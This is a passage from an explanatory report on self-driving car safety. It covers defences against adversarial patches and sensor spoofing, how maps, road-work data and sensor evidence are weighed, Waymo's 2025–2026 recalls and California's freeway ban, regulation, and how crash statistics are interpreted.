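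ObjectSeeker lost only about 1% of normal performance and could guarantee detection for two to six times as many objects as the previous method. Against a small patch far from the object, the previous method could guarantee detection for about 30% of objects in one dataset and 10% in another. ObjectSeeker's guarantee mainly covers attacks that use a single patch, and it fails if the patch covers too much of the object. ObjectSeeker also does not stop appearing attacks, because it keeps objects found in any part of the image.

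This takes considerable extra computing. With ten horizontal and ten vertical lines, the detector would have to run 40 extra times for every image, or 800 extra times a second for a camera that records 20 images a second.

A proof about clean test images does not establish whether a car can trust the image in front of it, which may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing how the answer changes as up to four masks cover different parts of the image. In a standard classification test with patches 16 pixels wide, it certified 35.1% of patched images, while the best earlier method certified none. This is an advance, but a car could not stop every time the method failed to certify an image, which happened for about 65% of the patched images. The test also used single photographs of everyday objects, not road scenes.

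### Checks over time and between sensors

Real objects rarely vanish between frames. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) uses this to detect hiding attacks by comparing the detector's output with its output for an earlier frame. The method runs in real time and performed well on recorded driving. It is weak against a patch that has hidden an object ever since the object came into range, because the detector's earlier outputs don't include the object either.

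Sahu and colleagues' detector compares the views from three overlapping cameras, as well as successive frames. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 with no attack. With that many attack-free samples, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.17%, which at 20 frames a second would be two false alarms a minute, too many for a car to stop for each one. The researchers tested the detector only on the three kinds of attack it had trained on, and not against anyone who knew how it worked.

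In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) found on small research cars that flooding the system with data cut the frame rate but hardly changed the steering, while projected lane lines changed the steering without slowing the computer. A monitor that tracks only the computer's workload would therefore miss the projected lines.

Plausibility checks test whether a detected object is consistent with physics. A real car blocks laser pulses and leaves an empty area behind it in the lidar scan. If the scan contains points from the road directly behind a supposed car, the car is probably fake. This check works best for large, nearby objects, and an attacker who can also remove points could create the expected empty area.

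Comparing sensors depends on their data describing the same moment. *SoK* reports a demonstration on recorded data in which delaying the lidar by one second made the fused detector miss a vehicle only 10 metres ahead. Tracking can also fail. When the researchers switched an object's label from car to motorcycle for half a second, the tracker started a new track for a motorcycle and deleted the car's history. Sensor comparison and tracking help prevent a detector's errors from causing a crash, but an attacker can target them too.

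### A stop sign that only the map contains

A stored map is another check on the sensors, and stickers or lights on a sign cannot alter it. Suppose the map shows a stop sign at a junction and the camera finds none. Assume that crews have really removed one mapped sign in 10,000, and that the camera misses one sign in 100. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the sign is gone:

P(gone) = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 1%

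The car should follow the map, because the camera's error rate of 1% is 100 times the rate at which signs disappear.

More evidence can reverse the answer if it is independent. If a second look, with its own 1% chance of missing the sign, also finds no sign, the probability that the sign is gone rises to 50%. A third such look raises it to 99%. Looks from cars on different days might be nearly independent, but successive frames from one car would not be.

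A hiding attack changes the calculation because it can make every attempt to detect a sign fail. The right-hand column below assumes that someone has tampered with one sign in 10,000 so well that no camera detects it.

| Independent looks that found no sign | Chance that it is gone, with no tampering | Chance that it is gone, if tampering is as common as removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
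| 3 | 99% | 50% |

With tampering, more camera observations never raise the probability above 50%, because a removed sign and a perfectly hidden one produce the same camera data. Other evidence can tell the two apart. Lidar might still detect the post and flat plate of a hidden sign, or staff could check the photographs.

When the map shows a stop sign that the sensors don't detect, the car should usually stop, even if the sign is probably gone. If running a real stop sign is 1,000 times as harmful as stopping needlessly, stopping is better whenever the chance that the sign is still there is above about 0.1%. The company can then correct the map, so the car never has to decide alone whether the sign is gone.

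A rule that the car should follow whichever source is stricter, the map or the sensors, works for most stop signs, but it would let a false 5 km/h sign beside a motorway slow every car that detected it. When a sign shows an unexpectedly low limit, the limit stored in the map and the speed of surrounding traffic are better evidence than one sign.

### Why the map cannot overrule cones

The same reasoning gives the opposite answer for a closed lane. Suppose that crews have closed one in 1,000 of the lane sections a car meets. The software recognises 90% of closures and wrongly reports one in an open lane once in 10,000 sections. If it reports a closure on a lane that the map shows as open, then

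P(closed) = 0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 90%

The numbers are invented, but two real differences produce the result. Temporary closures are far more common than removed stop signs. Detecting a row of cones is also stronger evidence than failing to detect a sign, because a detector can miss a sign for many ordinary reasons but seldom reports a dozen cones on an empty road.

The map is unlikely to show that a crew closed a lane an hour ago. *The Fluorescent Veil* recommends maps as protection against altered signs, but adds that cars still need their sensors when conditions change unexpectedly or map updates arrive late.

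So the car has to trust cones, which leaves it open to the pranks described earlier. To tell a prank from a real closure, it needs access to a record of official closures.

### Digital reports of road works

In the United States, road agencies can publish their closures in a common format called the Work Zone Data Exchange. An entry gives the position, the dates and the effect on traffic. It can also list each lane as open or closed and mark whether a date or position is verified or estimated. Agencies take part voluntarily and can leave out the lane details, so an entry may show that a road has work on it but not where a car can drive.

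Such reports are most useful for work planned in advance, such as the ramp closures in Phoenix that Waymo's cars drove past.

A missing report is much weaker evidence. Suppose that 1 in 100 cone arrangements is not a real closure, because a prankster set it up or a crew left it behind, and that these false closures never appear in the data. If the data include a share c of real closures, the odds that unreported cones mark a real closure are 99 × (1 − c) to 1.

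| Share of real closures in the data | Chance that unreported cones mark a real closure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 9% |

Even at 99.9% coverage, the 9% chance of driving into a road crew is far too high. The car can use the data to add a closure it has not detected, but not as a reason to ignore cones. Remote staff could still use the data to decide which stopped car to check first.

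If reports arrive 30 minutes late, a closure from midnight to five is missing from the data for its first half hour and still listed for half an hour after the lane reopens. A crew that fills a pothole in 20 minutes would leave before the report arrived. Planned dates can also be wrong, since rain may postpone the work while the published entry stays the same.

Connected cones reduce the delay. A cone or arrow board with a satellite receiver and a modem can report its position as soon as a crew sets it out. But the position may not be accurate enough to identify the lane. If a cone stands in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide and its sideways error has a standard deviation of 3 metres, the report places it in the correct lane only 45% of the time. With a standard deviation of 66 centimetres, this rises to 99%. The car can use the report to anticipate a closure and its own sensors to find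 the edge. A connected cone can also run out of battery, or keep transmitting after a crew loads it onto a truck.

Power-outage data could warn a company about dark traffic lights, even with some delay. In the San Francisco power cut, the first signals failed about five hours before requests for help surged, so a report that arrived an hour late would still have left time to add staff or withdraw cars. However, a utility's outage map can't show precisely which lights are dark, because it shows areas without power and some traffic lights in those areas may have backup batteries. A car should therefore never let an outage report overrule a red light that it can detect.

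### False reports

Each new source of data gives attackers something else to falsify. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart of 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam on a nearly empty street. Tesla's emergency closures begin with a phone call, so the company has to verify the caller's identity.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested false data among simulated cars that share what their sensors detect. On 9 of 12 clear roads, the data made the victim car brake for no reason, losing about half its speed within a second on average. In another test, the false data made a stopped vehicle in the victim's lane appear to be outside it. The victim car braked late in 4 of 10 runs, and in the worst one it came within a tenth of a second of a collision. The researchers' consistency check detected the attack in all 22 runs.

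Digital signatures can show who sent a report. *MobilBye* (2019) proposed that each road sign carry a printed, signed code with the sign's type and coordinates, so that a car could reject a forged sign or one copied from elsewhere. It also suggested checking signs against a shared database, but warned that hackers or false satellite signals could defeat this check. Signed information can still be false, because an authorised contractor can enter the wrong street or a thief can use a stolen password.

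The safest use of a road-work report is to change the route early. A report can reach a car several minutes before the car reaches the closure, so the car doesn't need to brake suddenly. If reports can only make the car more cautious and never cancel an obstacle it has detected, a false report can't send it into a trench.

A mistaken road-closure report can divert hundreds of cars at once, whereas a traffic cone usually stops only one. Before closing a busy street to its whole fleet, a company could check whether its cars are still driving through normally. If several have just used the lane reported closed without meeting any cones, the report is probably wrong or early, and a person should review it.

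## Recalls, permits and crash statistics as tests of whether failures are fixed

Waymo can install new software in its whole fleet within two weeks. Checking whether the software has fixed a fault takes much longer, and US federal rules leave most of that checking to the company. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts on defects afterwards. A company has to report a safety defect within five working days, counted from when the company itself decides that the defect exists.

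The table follows the construction-zone failures of spring 2026 through this process, using the dates in the recall report that NHTSA published.

| Step | What happened | What Waymo had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Thirteen cars passed closure signs or entered closed lanes between 11 April and 18 May | Nothing, since federal rules require reports of crashes and not of cars in closed lanes |
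| Company review | A safety committee met from 20 April and again on 19 May, and a higher board on 1 and 8 June | Whatever its own committees asked for |
| Limit on driving | Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of incidents | Nothing |
| Recall filing | Waymo reported the defect on 12 June | The defect, the number of cars, the history and the planned remedy |
| Regulator's response | NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 17 June | Eight quarterly progress reports, then three annual ones |
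| Software update | Waymo updated the cars from 16 to 29 June | That the update passed its own validation |

The progress reports mainly give the number of vehicles that have received the remedy. That number is useful when a million owners have to bring their cars to a dealer, because many never do. Waymo owns all its cars, so all of them receive the remedy almost at once, and the number doesn't measure whether the remedy works.

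A remedy doesn't have to eliminate the fault either. Waymo recalled 1,212 cars in 2025 after collisions with gates and chains, and the recall notice said new software had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of more, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers*. All the cars had received that software by 26 December 2024, before the recall.

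| Recall | First known incident | Remedy in every car | Report to NHTSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, 25E084 | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 |
| Floods, 26E026 | 20 April 2026 | Driving limits the same day, with software still to come | 1 May 2026 |
| Construction zones, 26E035 | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 |
| Police directions, 26E087 | 8 May 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
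| Closed freeway lanes, 26E086 | 1 October 2026 | None by 30 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 |

The flood recall shows that a recall's first remedy may not fix the failure. Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. NHTSA's reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required an amended report describing the actual remedy. The limits made a car less likely to meet deep water but no better at stopping for it. They had been in place for weeks when several Waymos were caught in the Atlanta floods.

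### Three attempts to keep cars out of closed lanes

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes after each of three attempts to prevent it. In April the company restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, which included better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes. A software update followed in June, and Waymo began to resume freeway trips on 25 June, four days before the last car had the update. Cars began entering closed lanes again on 1 October. Waymo made its third attempt, a change in operations, on 6 November, and three days later three more cars drove into a coned-off closure.

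The spring incidents give a rough idea of how long a test of the June update should have been. They fell on three days within a period of 38. If the update had done nothing and bad days kept arriving at random at that rate, the chance of *n* days without one would be

P(no bad day) = exp(−3n / 38)

At a rate of 3 failures in 38 days, a week without a failure would happen 58% of the time even if the update did nothing, so it would be very weak evidence of a fix. It takes 38 days without a failure to bring that chance down to 5%. The true rate was probably higher, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of that period, though starting and ending the count on days with failures tends to inflate the estimate.

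The incidents counted in the November recall begin on 1 October, 98 days after freeway trips resumed. If the update had been useless, the chance of no incidents in those 98 days would be about 0.04% by the formula. So if the summer really was free of them, the update probably helped, at least with the kinds of closure it was designed for.

Something may have changed in the autumn. Freeway service had expanded to Austin in September, and the November recall includes sixth-generation cars, unlike the June one. Some of the new closures also involved patrol cars. The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles, but by Waymo's description only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, which would not cover a traffic break on an open freeway. Waymo has not said publicly which of these explanations is right.

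### The California freeway ban

On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department announced the order six days later. Waymo can still test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and it voluntarily paused driverless freeway trips in other states.

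The DMV cited two incidents: the three cars in the closure near Burlingame and the car that tried to pass a highway patrol traffic break. (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the Burlingame closure to 5 November. The recall filing records three cars entering closed lanes on 9 November, which fits the timing in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* better.) A department spokesperson told KQED that both came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents, so the regulator had already accepted one set of fixes.

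To get the ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV has not published a pass mark or a timetable. On 30 November Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on the remedy.

A pass mark would not be hard to define. If a car handles *n* independent closures without an error, its true error rate is below about 3 / n with 95% confidence, by the statistical rule of three. To show a rate below one in 10,000, Waymo would need 30,000 closures without an error. Fifty test cars that each drove through 20 closures a night could reach that number in a month. But the closures have to be different, since a thousand passes through the same row of cones provide little more evidence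 than one.

### School buses and a fix that may not have worked

The school-bus recall began in autumn 2025, when news media showed video of a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the investigation. After Austin's school district complained of 19 violations, Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether a fix existed and whether the company would file a recall for it.

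Waymo had traced the school bus failures to a software release dated 20 August 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These had caused no known trouble with school buses until the release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault. Before deciding on a recall, its safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

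The company had installed a correction in all 3,067 cars by 17 November. In December it said it believed its fixes were sufficient and refused the request from Texas to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By then the Austin district had recorded another violation, on 1 December, CBT News reported. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is looking into further cases from January 2026.

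In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified happened after the date on which Waymo said every car had the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't calculate incident rates before and after the fix.

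The correction may well have worked even though the cars still passed buses. The recall defined the defect narrowly, as moving off too early because the software classifies the car as blocking someone. A car that passes a bus because it never detected the stop arm has a different fault, which the correction would not fix. An engineer could honestly say the reported defect was fixed, but parents and regulators care whether cars still pass buses.

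Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because someone has to record a violation and issue the citation, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

### California's new rules

California's rules of April 2026 collect some of the evidence that federal reports leave out. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main provisions, some of which take effect in stages:

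- Police can issue a company with a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation.
- Companies must report immobilised cars, system failures and hard braking, as well as collisions and miles driven.
- Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- Emergency officials can declare a closed area, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.
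- The department can limit a fleet's size, speed, locations or weather conditions without suspending the whole permit.

The freeway ban is a limit of the last kind. A regulator that can only stop a whole service may hesitate to act on a fault confined to one type of road.

Two of the other rules address problems from the San Francisco power cut. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times during the outage and spent almost three hours on the phone, or nearly six minutes a call, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a summary of a Fast Company investigation. A rule that calls be answered within 30 seconds would shorten the wait but not necessarily the conversation. The two-minute rule also works only if the cars can move. A robotaxi waiting for a remote answer at a junction where the traffic lights are out could not leave until it got one, unless its software let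 it go without one.

Before applying to run a commercial service, a company must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle and its operation are safe. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a failure shows only that failures happen less than about once every 17,000 miles. The test miles can reveal a system that is plainly unready. Evidence about unusual closures and tampering has to come from the safety case, and none of the main provisions mentions tampering.

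### The UN rules

Many countries outside the United States, including Britain, Japan and the members of the European Union, apply vehicle regulations agreed at the United Nations. In these countries, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that drive on motorways at up to 130 km/h while a person stays ready to take over. Its examples of unplanned events include roadworks and missing lane markings. The system must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects such an event. If the driver doesn't respond, the car may begin to stop on its own after ten seconds. It should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, with its hazard lights on.

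At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in those ten seconds and another 163 while braking, so an orderly stop takes more than half a kilometre. That is over twice the length of the row of cones that closes a lane on a 65 mph freeway. A car that recognises the closure only when it reaches the first cones can't make an orderly stop and has to avoid a collision by itself, which the regulation requires it to be able to do.

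For robotaxis, which have nobody to hand control to, the UN's newer rules on automated driving rely on a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, physical tests, and reports from cars in service. This resembles California's approach, in which an outside authority judges the evidence before granting approval.

Two other regulations deal with software. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have an approved process for updates and to check whether an update affects anything the authority has approved. Such a check should catch a change like the August 2025 release that led Waymos to drive past school buses, but only if it includes tests around stopped buses. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to assess and manage cyberattacks. Its list of example threats mostly covers servers, communications, updates and the car's own code, and also includes false satellite signals. Stickers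 on a stop sign involve no break-in, so a company with excellent computer security could still be vulnerable to them.

### What the crash comparison measured

Waymo answers criticism of individual failures with its crash record. When it announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, as quoted in Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. Potter reports that the company has more recently claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes.

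The most detailed peer-reviewed support comes from Waymo's own safety researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, in the journal Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025. They used the crash reports that NHTSA requires to calculate Waymo's crash rate over 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025. They calculated the same rate for human drivers from police data, matched to Waymo's cities, road types and vehicle types, and sorted the crashes into eleven kinds.

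The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at junctions. Those that injured someone were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also fell by statistically significant amounts. Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the eleven groups.

These differences are too large to dismiss as chance. Critics mostly question the human average used for comparison. It includes drunk, exhausted and speeding drivers and many old cars, so beating it doesn't show that a Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo would reply that its cars replace some of those drunk drivers, which is a fair point about public health but less helpful to a parent asking whether the car will stop for a school bus.

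The human crash rate is also uncertain because people don't report every crash to the police. A common estimate is that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so researchers may divide the police count by 0.68. If the 82% figure includes that correction, it would fall to about 74% without it. That is still a large difference, and airbag crashes, which are harder to leave unreported, show a difference in the same direction.

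For closed lanes, a more important limit is that the data end ten months before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, so the study can't show how safe those rides are.

Deaths are too rare for a firm answer. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about 2.5 in 200 million. A fleet with the same death rate would have about an 8% chance of driving 200 million miles without a death. Koopman has made this objection for years. He and the law professor William Widen also argue that a good average does not excuse negligent driving in a particular case, or a system that saves some people while putting others at more risk.

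### One fault in every car

In the recall reports for school buses, floods and construction zones, Waymo estimated that 100% of the listed vehicles had the defect. This is normal for software. A worn brake hose affects one car, but every car with the August 2025 release had the defect that could make it drive past a school bus.

A fault shared across a fleet can change the danger without changing the average number of errors. Suppose 100 human drivers pass a confusing closure and each has an independent 1% chance of driving into it. On average one does, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in ten million. Now suppose that 1% of closures completely confuse a robotaxi's software, and 100 robotaxis pass each closure. The average is still one car per closure, but at one closure in a hundred, all 100 cars drive in. A road crew can probably get out of the way of one car, but may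 not be able to avoid many. Real fleets fall somewhere between these two cases, since traffic and lighting differ from one car to the next.

The average can also improve while a new fault spreads. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and a robotaxi fleet has 0.8, a reduction of 80%. An update then introduces a fault that causes one extra injury crash every 10 million miles. The fleet's rate rises to 0.9, but the reduction is still 77.5%. Over 10 million miles, the expected number of crashes goes from 8 to 9, while chance alone typically moves it by about 3, so nobody could find the fault from the total. They would have to examine individual crashes or test the software in the situation it handles badly.

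Many of these failures would not appear in the crash total. Cars entered closed lanes 11 times in the autumn without crashing, and the 12 cited school-bus violations caused no crashes either. GSMinfo reports that San Francisco's bus drivers have logged more than 100 problems with Waymos. It also reports that the mayor's office now believes the cars do well in ordinary conditions and fail in unusual ones, which fits the evidence.

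Crash rates are even less useful for judging how well cars withstand deliberate tampering, because so few of the miles involved an attacker. If somebody publishes a method that works on one car, it may well work on every car with the same sensors and software, and attacks could go from none to dozens in a week without any change in how the cars drive.
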